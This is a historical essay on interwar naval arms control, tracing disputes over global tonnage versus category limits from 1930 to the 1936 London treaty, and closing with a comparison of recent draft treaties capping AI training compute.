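The American delegation said it assumed that the third rule did not apply to powers that had signed the Washington and London treaties. The Americans probably wanted to protect the percentages agreed in London, though Article 13 already did so. Read literally, their exemption also covered France and Italy, which had signed both treaties and had the most interest in transfer. The rule would then have regulated almost nothing, since few other navies were likely to exceed 100,000 tons. Even Spain had got only 80,000 tons at Rome in 1924.

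The most surprising reservation came from Italy, whose delegate sided with Cecil on the first rule. Italy would let navies transfer submarine tonnage freely to destroyers and small cruisers, he said, but would oppose any transfer in the other direction. In 1927 Italy had wanted each navy to be free to use its whole total for submarines. It probably changed its position because the French submarine fleet was well ahead of its own and could have grown further under free transfer. The Spanish delegate protested that the rules were a compromise, and that the Commission had adopted them with no reservation except the British one.

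Italy also proposed to merge Articles 11 and 12 and drop Table I, so that the convention would show only tonnage by category. This too was odd for a government that had defended global tonnage for four years. Gibson reported a conversation that may explain it in *The Chairman of the American Delegation on the Preparatory Commission (Gibson)*. Rosso, an Italian diplomat who was negotiating with the French in Geneva, told him that Italy wanted to avoid stating levels that people could compare, since these would leave it "in a visibly inferior position". If France declared a building programme, Rosso would advise Rome to divide the same tonnage differently among the categories to make comparison as hard as possible. A single total per navy is the easiest figure to compare, so a government that could not match the French total had a reason to prefer figures by category.

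Other delegates worried about how the figures would be used later. The Commission considered adding a second table for the tonnage each state thought it needed, much like the first column of the French plan of 1927. Instead it opened Article 11 with the words "Throughout the duration of the present Convention", to show that the totals were temporary. China, Spain, Persia, Romania and Yugoslavia still stated that their figures would set no precedent. Yugoslavia, supported by Finland, pointed out that a limit meant something different for a new state, which was still building its first fleet, than for an old naval power with a complete one.

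Behind all this stood Italy's general reservation, which repeated Grandi's position in London that ratios and totals must come before any method.

### The Bases of Agreement, March 1931

Italy cared most about its ratio with France. British experts had joined the two countries' talks, and in February 1931 British ministers took over. According to Hansard's *Mr. Alexander's Statement* (1931), Alexander and the foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, left for Paris on 23 February, reached a provisional arrangement with Briand and the French navy minister, and then took it to Mussolini and Grandi in Rome. On 1 March they announced complete agreement.

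The document, called the Bases of Agreement, avoided the question of parity by limiting what France and Italy could build. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Franco-Italian Naval Accord* (1931) summarises the terms:

- Each country could complete two capital ships of 23,333 tons with 12-inch guns by the end of 1936, and its capital-ship total would rise from 175,000 to 181,000 tons.
- Each could complete 34,000 tons of aircraft carriers.
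- After their 1930 programmes, neither would build more heavy cruisers, and new light cruisers could only replace scrapped ships.
- Neither would build submarines beyond its 1930 programme except as replacements. France could keep its 81,989 tons.

Britain thought the French submarine figure too high, but promised not to use it as grounds for raising its own London limits before the disarmament conference of 1932. France and Italy would build about the same tonnage of new ships. France would keep its larger total, though by 1936 much of its lead would consist of old or obsolete ships. Italy could therefore claim equality in new construction while France kept its superiority, as long as nobody settled when France could replace those old ships.

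An aide-mémoire in *The British Chargé (Campbell) to the Secretary of State* explains the dispute that the drafting committee had to settle within weeks. The French argued that the agreement limited only ships to be completed by the end of 1936, so they could begin replacing old ships in 1935 and 1936 as long as they finished the new ones after 1936. The British and Italians answered that all three governments had agreed to include Article 19 of the London treaty, which allowed early replacements only for ships due to become too old between 1937 and 1939.

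The British gave the permitted French construction as follows:

| French ships | Tons |
|---|---|
| To be completed by the end of 1936 | 136,438 |
| Capital ship begun but not completed by then | 23,333 |
| Early replacements for ships too old by 1937–1939 | 5,533 |
| Total | 165,304 |

This came to about 27,550 tons a year over six years. If France could start all of it in the first four years and then begin other ships, it could lay down about 41,300 tons a year. The U.S. Naval Institute had reported only 22,000 tons a year. That is close to one-sixth of the first line of the table, so it probably left out the unfinished ships. The New Zealand Herald's *Naval Accord in Danger* (1931) put the disputed French replacements at about 70,000 tons.

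Each side had some support for its reading. The last sentence of the Bases said that the arrangement set no precedent for whether or how ships still over age at the end of 1936 "may be ultimately replaced". The British took this as proof that France had agreed to wait, but the sentence left a future question open and was weak evidence about what a state could start building in 1935. The French delegates told the press that they had informed Henderson of their claim and believed the Italians had accepted it, while the Italians said they had only just heard of it. The ministers may have reached agreement in March only because they had not checked whether they understood its terms the same way.

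On 20 April France offered to start none of the disputed replacements before July 1935. The British objected that France could still begin a whole year's programme between July and December. They proposed to let the naval conference due in 1935 decide whether France and Italy could start more ships in 1936. If the conference could not agree, the limit of 165,000 tons would remain in force. Italy accepted this proposal, but France did not.

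In early May the American ambassador in London asked about an agreement, ending in July 1935, that would limit the ships begun instead of those completed. According to Campbell's aide-mémoire, negotiators had tried to limit construction directly in November 1930. Italy had then demanded an annual programme at least as large as the French one to protect its claim to parity, and France had refused. Alexander also feared that a large French programme would encourage smaller powers to ask for more tonnage at Geneva.

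### Which years should count?

The French gave up on the Bases in August 1931. In a memorandum that Marriner (1931) sent to Washington in *The Chargé in France (Marriner) to the Acting Secretary of State*, they blamed the misunderstanding over replacements and Japanese objections to the plan for scrapping old battleships. France proposed to leave capital ships and carriers to the existing treaties and to limit only the yearly construction of smaller surface ships and submarines. Each country would build 25 per cent less than its own average from 1922 to 1930.

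France had authorised 292,587 tons of these ships in that period and Italy 201,232. The cut would have reduced France's average from 32,510 tons to 24,383, and Italy's from 22,359 to 16,769. Separate ceilings would have limited submarines in service to 81,989 tons for France and 52,700 for Italy.

In *The Chargé in Italy (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, Kirk (1931) forwarded the Italian reply, which objected to the choice of years. Italy had laid down only 8,563 tons from 1922 to 1924, during a political crisis and an economic reorganisation, while France had laid down 75,225. The Italians thought the last six years would be fairer. Subtracting the early tonnage from the nine-year totals shows only roughly how much this mattered, because the French counted ships authorised and the Italians counted ships laid down.

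| Years used for the average | France after the 25% cut, tons a year | Italy after the 25% cut, tons a year | French lead in new ships over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–1930, the French proposal | 24,383 | 16,769 | About 45,700 |
| 1925–1930, the years Italy preferred | About 27,200 | About 24,100 | About 18,500 |

The Italian choice would have narrowed the gap by letting both countries build more. As at Rome in 1924, the dispute was about the starting point. A percentage cut preserves whatever difference existed in the years chosen, even though it looks neutral.

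The Italians also pointed out that the Bases had given France a lead of at most 6,800 tons in new ships, and that this lead depended on counting twelve old French torpedo boats. If the boats were exempt from the limits, the two countries would build about the same tonnage. France wanted them counted, apparently because it would then have the right to replace them. An exemption usually helps a ship's owner, but under a limit on new construction it could be a disadvantage.

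Finally, the French plan left large ships out. Under the existing treaties, France could also build 17,975 tons of battleships and carriers each year, which brought its permitted construction to about 42,360 tons a year. This was more than the French proposal of April, which Italy had already refused. Italy asked to return to the Bases and offered to help remove the remaining difficulties, but the talks produced no treaty.

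### Hoover's cuts of June 1932

The disarmament conference opened in February 1932 with the draft convention to discuss but no naval agreement between France and Italy. On 22 June the American delegate read out Hoover's plan to reduce the world's armaments by nearly a third. *Declaration by Mr. Gibson* (Gibson, 1932) set the naval cuts entirely by category. The plan would cut the number and tonnage of battleships by a third, carriers, cruisers and destroyers by a quarter, and submarines by a third. It proposed no global tonnage and no right of transfer.

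Under the American plan, no navy could have kept more than 35,000 tons of submarines or more than 40 boats, and no boat could have exceeded 1,200 tons. Cutting the London treaty's limit of 52,700 tons by a third would have left 35,133, so the ceiling would have taken only another 133 tons each from Britain, the United States and Japan. France, which had spent ten years protecting its submarine tonnage, would have faced the largest cut. A one-third cut would have reduced its 81,989 tons to 54,659, but the ceiling would have reduced them to 35,000, a cut of 57 per cent.

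For cruisers, Gibson explained that Britain and the United States would both calculate the 25 per cent cut from the British total of 339,000 tons, which gives 254,250 each. Within their totals, each could have up to 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers, while Japan could have up to 90,000. Britain's limit was already 146,800 tons, so only the Americans and Japanese would have given up heavy cruiser tonnage. Since the three-power treaty did not cover French and Italian cruisers and destroyers, Hoover suggested calculating those two countries' strength roughly on the Bases of Agreement, an accord that had collapsed the year before.

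Gibson said the United States would scrap over 300,000 tons of ships and give up the right to build more than 50,000 tons. Baldwin's British proposals conflicted with Hoover's, and papers published by the U.S. Department of State list talks in London on the conflicts. At the end of the year, countries outside the existing treaties still had no naval limits.

### The British draft of March 1933

On 16 March 1933 Britain presented a complete new convention. Its naval chapter, printed in the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), abandoned the system of 1930. It had no global tonnage, no declared division of a total and no table of transfers. The five Washington powers would keep their existing limits until the end of 1936, and France and Italy would join the London treaty on special terms:

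| Type of ship | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | No new ships | No new ships |
| Light cruisers and destroyers, new construction 1933–1936 | 34,298 tons | 27,173 tons |
| Submarines | No new boats; total left blank | No new boats |
| Capital ships | No new ships | One ship of up to 26,500 tons |

Like the Bases, the draft controlled new ships and left the final ratio undecided. The French lead in light cruisers and destroyers was 7,125 tons, close to the 6,800 tons in dispute in 1931. The British still could not give a figure for the French submarine fleet.

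The British draft would have let France and Italy freely exchange light cruisers for destroyers when replacing old ships, as Britain had offered them in London in February 1930. Smaller navies would have had the same right, but this would have given them less freedom than the 1930 rules. Under those rules, a hypothetical navy with 20,000 tons of small capital ships, 50,000 tons of light cruisers and destroyers and 10,000 tons of submarines could have divided 70,000 tons among surface ships as it liked, compared with only 50,000 tons under the British draft.

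The League of Nations' *Annexes to Chapter 2* (1933) would have capped light cruisers, destroyers and submarines in navies outside the Washington treaty at the tonnages those navies had reported to the League for 1932. Those navies could have laid down new ships only to replace old ones. Yugoslavia and Finland had warned in 1930 that a new state needed time to build its first fleet, but under this rule a state with no ships to replace could not have built any.

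The British presented their chapter as a way to stabilise navies until the end of 1936, and it expressly created no permanent ratio or precedent. That helps to explain why they dropped the more elaborate system. If a state may build only a few ships over less than four years, it has few chances to change its mix of ship types, so the right to change that mix is worth less. The draft left lasting limits to a 1935 conference of all the naval powers that signed. Germany left the disarmament conference in October 1933, and neither the naval chapter of 1930 nor its British replacement came into force.

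## 1931 to 1936: building under the limits and the end of tonnage totals

With the League's conference stalled, the London treaty of 1930 was the only agreement in force limiting the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and those limits bound only Britain, the United States and Japan. Hall finds that Britain and the United States kept these ships at almost exactly their pre-treaty level for the first four years, well below what the treaty allowed. Japan was already near its limit in every class in 1930 and stayed there. In its building programmes of 1931 and 1934, Japan ordered as many ships as it could while appearing to comply, and timed many of them for completion in 1937, just after the limits were due to end.

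American naval officers wanted to treat the limits as targets. In October 1930 the General Board argued that the treaty rested on a balance of power, and that "the balance fails unless each navy is actually composed of the specified tonnages". Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* shows that this argument had little effect. The Senate had already voted down a resolution declaring that the United States intended to build its full allowance, Hoover saw the treaty as a step towards further disarmament, and Congress authorised no expansion up to the limits while he was president. Japan therefore had more cruisers than the United States for the life of the treaty, according to Hall, and more submarines than either the United States or Britain, although all three had the same submarine limit.

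### Fifteen guns on a light cruiser

The treaty allowed light cruisers to be as large as heavy ones, and Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers. In 1931 it began building the four light cruisers of the Mogami class, which it declared at 8,500 tons and armed with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The United States replied with the Brooklyn class, which Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) attributes to the 1930 treaty. Britain had been asking for smaller cruisers since 1927 but now felt obliged to build large ones too.

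| Class | Navy | Ships | Tons each, as declared | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mogami | Japan | 4 | 8,500 | Fifteen of 6.1 inches |
| Brooklyn | United States | 7 | About 9,700 | Fifteen of 6 inches |
| Southampton | Britain | 5 | 9,100 | Twelve of 6 inches |

These ships were light cruisers only by the treaty's definition. By the shell weights that the Americans had compared in the 1920s, fifteen 6-inch guns fired 1,500 pounds of shell at once, and the nine 8-inch guns of a typical American heavy cruiser fired 2,250. The 6-inch guns could deliver the same weight over time by firing one and a half times as fast, and they could fire faster than that. The 8-inch gun still had the advantage at long range and against thick armour.

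Building larger cruisers meant that Britain could build fewer, as the Admiralty had predicted in 1927. Britain could complete 91,000 tons of new cruisers by the end of 1936, enough for fifteen ships of 6,000 tons but only ten of 9,100. Although the 1930 treaty had removed the 8-inch gun from most new cruisers, the pressure to make them bigger remained.

Japan also cheated on weight. Hall notes that its heavy cruisers of the Nachi and Atago classes, declared at 10,000 tons each, reportedly displaced some 3,000 tons more. The Mogami class was also overweight. In 1939 and 1940, after the limits had ended, Japan replaced each Mogami-class ship's fifteen guns with ten 8-inch guns. This turned 34,000 declared tons of light cruisers into heavy cruisers, equal to 31 per cent of Japan's old heavy-cruiser limit. The 10 per cent transfer that France had proposed for every category would have allowed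 only a third as much.

### Torpedo boats of 600 tons

Japan used the treaty's exemption for surface warships of 600 tons or less to build the four torpedo boats of the Chidori class, which were in effect small destroyers. They were so heavily armed for their size that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in March 1934. Japan built eight more to a revised, heavier design. If all twelve had weighed 600 tons, they would have added 7,200 tons, or about 7 per cent, to Japan's destroyer limit of 105,500 tons.

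France built twelve torpedo boats of about 610 tons, the La Melpomène class, and Italy built about thirty of the Spica type, nominally of 600 tons, though most were heavier. Neither country had a limit on destroyers, but both probably expected a later treaty to impose one and keep the exemption for small ships, as the League's 1930 draft had done. That draft exempted the same small ships from a single total, so the incentive to build them did not depend on separate limits for each ship type.

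### France and Italy without limits on smaller ships

The most distinctive French ships of the period fell between the London treaty's destroyer and cruiser categories. The six large destroyers of the Le Fantasque class displaced about 2,570 tons each and carried 5.5-inch guns, both above the treaty's limits for a destroyer. If Britain had built them, they would have counted against its cruiser tonnage. Naval Gazing remarks that France and Italy were inventing such in-between ships, and that the two countries' absence from the limits caused less trouble than one might expect.

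Hall's figures for 1934 support that judgement. France had about 700,000 tons built or building, including old ships, against an official ideal of 850,000, and led Italy by some 175,000 tons. France's submarine fleet, at roughly 82,000 tons, was larger than Britain's but only about 12 per cent of the French navy. That year the French navy minister, François Pietri, told the British he would consider cutting it to 80,000 tons if the European balance held, and cutting it further if France received compensation in other ship types.

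In the 1920s the British feared that France, if free to choose its own mix of ships, would put most of its tonnage into submarines. For at least four years after the London treaty France had that freedom, subject only to the limits on capital ships and carriers, and it did not do so. The comparison is imperfect, because France also had no limit on its total tonnage and so did not have to give up a cruiser for each group of submarines it built. But it suggests that the most France could legally build was a poor guide to what it would build. The French needed surface ships to face Italy and, increasingly, Germany.

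### Whether one total would have worked better

Separate limits for each ship type led navies to compete partly through designs near the boundaries between types, but only one of the three rules that shaped the ships of the 1930s depended on those limits. The 6.1-inch gun line existed only because the treaty limited heavy and light cruisers separately. The 10,000-ton maximum applied to individual ships, and France and Italy had always been willing to combine such a maximum with a single total for the whole fleet. Any treaty that does not count every launch and tug would have to include something like the 600-ton exemption.

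So a single total would have removed one of the three incentives. If the London treaty had given Japan the same 208,850 tons of cruisers without dividing it between heavy and light ships, Japan would have had no reason to put fifteen medium guns on a large hull, because it could have fitted 8-inch guns from the start. It could have had twenty heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons instead of twelve, and the United States could have had thirty-two instead of eighteen. Britain wanted fifty cruisers within 339,000 tons, so it would have had to choose between building ships that were too weak and building too few.

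Japan might have stopped well short of twenty heavy cruisers, since it also needed small cruisers to lead its destroyers, but the Mogami class suggests that it would have built more than twelve. The category limit kept the 8-inch gun off those four ships, though only for a few years. The divided limit was probably better than an undivided one, at least for Britain. A lower maximum size for light cruisers would have been better still.

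### Japan asks for one equal ceiling

The Washington treaty would continue after 1936 unless a signatory gave two years' notice, but the London limits would expire at the end of that year. Talks on a replacement began in June 1934, and Britain and the United States disagreed before Japan had said anything. The British again wanted seventy cruisers, ten of them over age, and another 50,000 tons of destroyers if other navies kept their submarines. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, came to propose keeping the existing ratios and, if possible, cutting every navy by 20 per cent. He reported home that the British position left almost no chance of agreement.

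Rear-Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto arrived in October to represent Japan. According to the newspaper report *Naval Parleys*, he told reporters that his government wanted to replace the ratios with global tonnage, and that all countries should have equal rights whatever the length of their coasts or sea routes. Under this plan, called the common upper limit, every navy could build up to the same ceiling. The Manawatu Standard's *World Navies* (1934) described the plan as leaving "considerable freedom inside the tonnage total".

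Japan had supported category limits since 1926, when they helped it seek a higher ratio in smaller ships. It no longer needed them once it claimed equality in everything. But it did not fully adopt the French method of a single total, because it also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which it called offensive. If battleships remained, it would insist on up to 120,000 tons of submarines, more than twice its London limit. Like Britain's last offer at Geneva in 1927, Japan's proposal combined one total with special restrictions on the types of ship the proposing country feared.

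The label "offensive" was flexible. In the plan Japan took to the League's 1932 conference, Admiral Osami Nagano asked navies to scrap long-range submarines and keep only short-range ones for coast defence, TIME's *International Japanese Plan* reported. Two years later Japan classed submarines in general as defensive. This matched its war plans, which called for submarines to attack American battleships and carriers crossing the Pacific.

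The equal ceiling would have changed the balance far more than any choice between totals and categories. The treaty limits for all ship types added up to about 1,202,000 tons for Britain, 1,186,000 for the United States and 763,000 for Japan, or 64 per cent of the American figure. Hall reports that Japan wanted the ceiling somewhat below the tonnage of its existing fleet. A ceiling of 700,000 tons, for example, would have cut Britain's allowance by about 502,000 tons, the United States' by 486,000 and Japan's by 63,000.

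### Why Britain and the United States refused

The Americans set out their objections to the Japanese plan in full on 15 January 1936, in a statement that Davis telegraphed home as *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. Davis argued that the plan kept ratios and merely set them at parity. Equal fleets would not give equal security, he said, because security also depended on distance, bases, coastlines, armies and outlying possessions, and "it is not possible to change geography". A well-placed country with an equal navy would have far more than it needed for defence. He also rejected the distinction between offensive and defensive ships, since either kind could serve either purpose.

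Japan replied that the United States could bring its whole fleet into the Pacific, so a smaller Japanese navy was at risk. The concern was real, but the Washington treaty had largely met it by forbidding new American and British bases in much of the western Pacific. With an equal fleet Japan could have dominated the region, and it had already occupied Manchuria in 1931. Davis had the stronger argument about security. He was less consistent about geography, because in 1934 he had resisted Britain's argument that its long sea routes justified more cruisers.

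As a compromise, British ministers were willing to accept a symbolic equal ceiling if Japan promised to build well below it. Japan's ambassador, Matsudaira, answered in November 1934 that his government could not accept "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios". The British then worked out a plan called the sloping line, under which Japan could narrow the gap a little before 1942 and much faster afterwards. They did not show it to the Americans, who would have refused it.

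Hall calls this search for a middle course the pursuit of a mirage. Evidence from Japanese politics supports his view. In June 1934 senior naval officers petitioned for an end to the Washington treaty, and a Japanese captain told the American naval attaché that no delegate who accepted the old ratio could return to Japan and live. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, which would expire along with the London limits on 31 December 1936. The U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934* (1934) called the notice "a source of genuine regret".

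### The last tonnage total

Britain meanwhile agreed to a new tonnage limit with Germany in June 1935. The German navy could grow to 35 per cent of British tonnage, about four times the 108,000 tons that the Versailles treaty allowed. The ratio applied in principle to each category of ship except submarines. Germany could build up to 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage, or up to 100 per cent after giving notice, as long as it gave up enough other ships to stay within 35 per cent overall.

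The agreement let Germany transfer tonnage into submarines, the one transfer Britain had refused France for almost a decade. Hall attributes Britain's decision to its weakness. The Admiralty expected Germany to build to 35 per cent with or without consent and hoped that an agreement would at least slow the building. It did not, because two weeks after Britain accepted the figure, Germany announced that it meant to reach it by 1942. The French were so angry that they refused to discuss naval limits for six months. Hitler renounced the agreement in 1939.

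### Japan leaves the conference

The five Washington powers met in London on 9 December 1935. Japan proposed the common upper limit again, but no other power supported it. Japan then offered to let Britain exceed the limit because of Britain's greater responsibilities, while insisting on parity with the United States. In doing so, Japan conceded that needs could justify unequal fleets, which weakened the case for a common limit. The British and Americans saw the offer as an attempt to divide them.

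Japan withdrew on 15 January 1936. Its spokesman blamed the other delegates' "adamant opposition" to the common upper limit, according to the newspaper report *Japan Withdraws*. Global tonnage had little to do with the breakdown. In his statement that day, Davis attacked the common upper limit and the list of offensive weapons, but he did not complain that navies would be free to divide their totals among ship types. The Americans would also have refused equal limits for each type.

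The remaining four powers could not easily keep tonnage totals while Japan built without any. France would not accept a new European limit after the Anglo-German agreement, and Britain was planning to rearm. TIME's *Naval Conference* reported that Davis still maintained that only limits on whole fleets were of real use, but admitted that "the situation has changed".

### Limits on single ships

The treaty that the United States, France and most of the British Empire signed on 25 March 1936 contained no tonnage totals, either for whole navies or by category. It limited only the size and guns of each ship. Such limits were easier to negotiate because they were the same for everyone, so no government had to accept a lower rank than another. They were to last until the end of 1942:

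- Capital ships could displace 35,000 tons and carry 14-inch guns. The gun limit would return to 16 inches unless all five Washington powers accepted 14 by April 1937.
- Aircraft carriers could displace 23,000 tons, down from 27,000.
- New cruisers could displace 8,000 tons and carry guns of 6.1 inches, and the parties would build no more heavy cruisers.
- Submarines could displace 2,000 tons.

The cruiser rule would have prevented more ships like the Mogami and Brooklyn classes. The treaty also banned new capital ships of less than 17,500 tons, so that a state could not build a slightly larger cruiser and call it a capital ship. Britain finally got the smaller cruisers it had wanted in 1927, though without any limit on their number.

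The treaty also put light cruisers and destroyers in one category of light surface vessels. According to the newspaper report *Naval Conference*, this was because some powers outside the 1930 limits had already built destroyers that did not fit the old definition. Ships such as the Le Fantasque class had made the old distinction impractical. The other navies lost nothing by dropping it, because neither category had a tonnage limit.

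France wanted to go further. It told Washington that every delegation except the American one would accept battleships of 28,000 tons with 12-inch guns, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*. The Americans refused to reduce the tonnage.

### Notice without a total

Britain had hoped to replace the totals with declarations. Under the plan described in the Auckland Star's *Japan Objects* (1935), each power would unilaterally announce what it meant to build over several years. No power would have had to sign an unequal ratio, but the published figures would have served much the same purpose. France and Italy preferred to exchange building programmes one year at a time. The conference examined British, French and Italian versions in January, according to the newspaper report *Japan's Wish*, and the British settled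 for annual notice.

Under the treaty, each party would send the others its yearly programme in confidence during the first four months of the year, and the main details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel. France and Italy had both offered advance notice in 1927, but in addition to a tonnage limit. The last column assumes, as before, that a submarine takes a year to build.

| Scheme | Limit on tonnage | What a state had to announce | When | Warning before a new submarine was ready |
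|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, 1927 | One total | Details of every warship | Six months before the keel | 18 months |
| French, revised, 1927 | One total with a declared division | Transfers between categories | One year before the keel | 24 months |
| London treaty, 1930 | By category | Details of each ship | Up to a month after the keel | About 11 months |
| London treaty, 1936 | None | Yearly programme and details of each ship | Four months before the keel | 16 months |

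The 1936 rule was closest to the Italian scheme, gave almost as much warning, and was an improvement on 1930. But under the Italian scheme, the invented navy with 50,000 tons of submarines had a fixed total of 300,000 tons, so a rival could have used its notice to work out what that navy would have to give up. Under the 1936 rule, a notice of sixty new submarines would have meant sixty more submarines, with no reduction elsewhere. A state could also depart from its announced programme if it thought circumstances had changed.

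Hall calls the escape clauses "loopholes big enough to steam a battleship through". A party could exceed the limits on individual ships if it went to war or if an outside power exceeded them, so the treaty depended on countries that had not signed. Italy stayed out until December 1938 because of League sanctions over its invasion of Abyssinia. The Soviet Union accepted the terms in 1937 only after Britain exempted its Far Eastern fleet and allowed it battleships with 16-inch guns and seven cruisers with 7.1-inch guns.

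Japan's refusal to accept the 14-inch gun limit, which the British proposed to it in January 1937, mattered most. According to Hull (1937), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*, Japan answered that it opposed limits on single ships without limits on whole fleets. The position was reasonable for a country that expected its rivals to outbuild it, since a navy with fewer ships needs each one to be more powerful. It was also convenient, because Japan was designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, which it laid down that November. By then the gun limit had gone back to 16 inches, and in 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons.

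## 2023 to 2026: capping AI computing as one pool or by use

The naval treaty of 1936 limited the size of individual ships but not how many each country could build. Similarly, most proposals to cap AI computing limit how much can go into one model but not how much a country uses in total.

Developers build a model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing a huge collection of it, usually in one long run on thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model to particular kinds of work. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces behaviour that scores well. Inference is the computing that runs a finished model for its users. Engineers measure all this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They write the totals as powers of ten,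 so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.

A cap can apply to each training run, as the Washington treaty's 35,000-ton limit applied to each battleship. It can apply to all the computing a state or company has, the counterpart of global tonnage. Or it can set separate limits for training, research and inference, as category limits did for cruisers and submarines. These parallels are inferences from the naval record. The AI proposals that mention the Washington treaty use it for other purposes.

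### One ceiling for each training run

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for international agreements since 2023. Most would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, with suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Proposals usually use compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because governments can detect and count the chips, which come from a few suppliers. But researchers disagree about whether to count only pretraining or also post-training and inference, a question of where to draw the line, like the one over cruiser guns in 1928.

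*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest draft treaties on AI computing. It bans AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and requires states to regulate those above 10^21, but despite its title it does not cap the world's computing. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so states would also have to switch off existing models above the threshold. States would report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold.

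*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer draft, published that November. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. The draft also prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it sets a lower limit of 10^23 for post-training. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could not retrain them on a large scale.

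Both drafts use the figure of 10^24 operations, but they count operations differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations or count the operations actually performed, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer gains nothing by switching to less precise arithmetic. Like the 1922 definition of standard displacement, the counting rule determines how much a state can build under a given limit.

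The figures in the November draft are consistent with one another. The draft exempts groups of chips no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips working at half their maximum speed, in which case 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The post-training limit is looser. It applies to each run, and the articles on definitions and training do not specify whether several runs on the same model are counted together. Ten runs of 10^23 FLOP would use as much computing as a full run of 10^24, so the limit's effect would depend largely on whether the inspectors approved them.

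*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is mainly about how an agreement should end. It assumes that the parties would limit the compute used to train an AI and raise that limit in steps as the risks became easier to manage. It recommends a first term of five years, with states able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice.

| Proposal | Limit on one training run | Limit on a state's total compute | Limits by use | Existing models above the limit |
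|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP; regulation from 10^21 | None | None | Banned |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | None, but a possible limit on yearly chip production | No amounts; some research banned | Allowed |
| Finke, 2026 | Figure left open | None | None | Probably allowed |

None of the three gives each state a pool of computing to divide as it likes, and none sets amounts for separate uses. An optional clause in the November draft comes closest to setting a total. It would let a council led by the United States and China limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to a level that allows for replacing old chips and modest growth. That is closer to the limits on new construction that France and Italy discussed in 1931 than to global tonnage.

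Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty to defend a threshold below the size of the largest existing models, saying that its displacement limits forced navies to scrap dozens of capital ships. They also cite its lists of ships, and its requirement to notify the other powers of replacements, to support an inventory of chips. The first precedent fits badly because navies scrapped those ships mainly to get down to the agreed size of each fleet, not because single ships exceeded 35,000 tons. The draft has no equivalent of a fleet total, and it would not make anyone delete a model.

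Finke cites the treaty because it put numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed, and then looks at how the treaty ended. The appendix wrongly places Japan's notice of termination at the end of a 24-year period, when Japan in fact gave notice in 1934, less than thirteen years after the signing.

A ceiling on the size of each training run, like the 1936 limits on ship size, applies equally to every state, so no government has to accept a lower rank. A cap on each state's total computing, or on its computing for each use, would require the United States and China to agree on a ratio. France and Italy accepted parity in capital ships and aircraft carriers in 1922, but never settled a ratio for their smaller ships.

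### One budget under both rules

Suppose a state has 300,000 H100s, one for each ton of the invented navy. It uses 50,000 to train models, 50,000 for research experiments and 200,000 to run models for customers. Each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that rate, 50,000 chips perform about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A rival wants to know how quickly the state could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

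| Rule | Most chips that can train | Days needed for 10^26 FLOP | Chips left for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of 300,000 chips | 300,000 | 8 | 0 |
| Limits by use, 50,000 for training | 50,000 | 47 | 250,000 |
| The same limits with a 10 per cent transfer | 55,000 | 43 | 245,000 |

The proportions are the same as for the navy's submarines, but the top row is much more realistic. The navy would have needed twenty years to replace all its surface ships with submarines, and would then have had no other ships. The state can switch its chips to another use by loading different software, provided that fast enough cables connect them, and it gives up their other uses for only eight days. If it does not want to cut off all its customers, it can divert half of the inference chips and finish in sixteen days.

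Computing, unlike tonnage, is also a flow. A cruiser kept in port this year can still be used next year, but an hour that a chip sits idle cannot be recovered. A limit on operations therefore has to name a period. If that period were a year and the training allowance equaled 50,000 chips working all year, the state could train on all 300,000 chips for 61 days and then stop. It would have obeyed a limit by use and still finished its first large model in eight days. To prevent that, the rule would have to cap the number of chips training at any one time.

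A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for each run would forbid the large model under either rule. But in a year the 50,000 training chips could complete about 780 runs at the ceiling. Navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit because a fleet of such ships was worth having. Hundreds of small models do not add up to a large one, but a developer can use them as experiments to learn how to get more from 10^24 FLOP. The November draft would allow inspectors to refuse such a programme, and a separate article restricts the research itself.

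### Why notice gives less warning

The French plan of 1927 would have given rivals two years' warning of a submarine, one from advance notice and one from the time needed to build it. If France had broken its promise to give notice, they would still have had the year of building time. If a state with chips already in place broke its promise, its rivals would have only the length of the run, which is eight days in the example.

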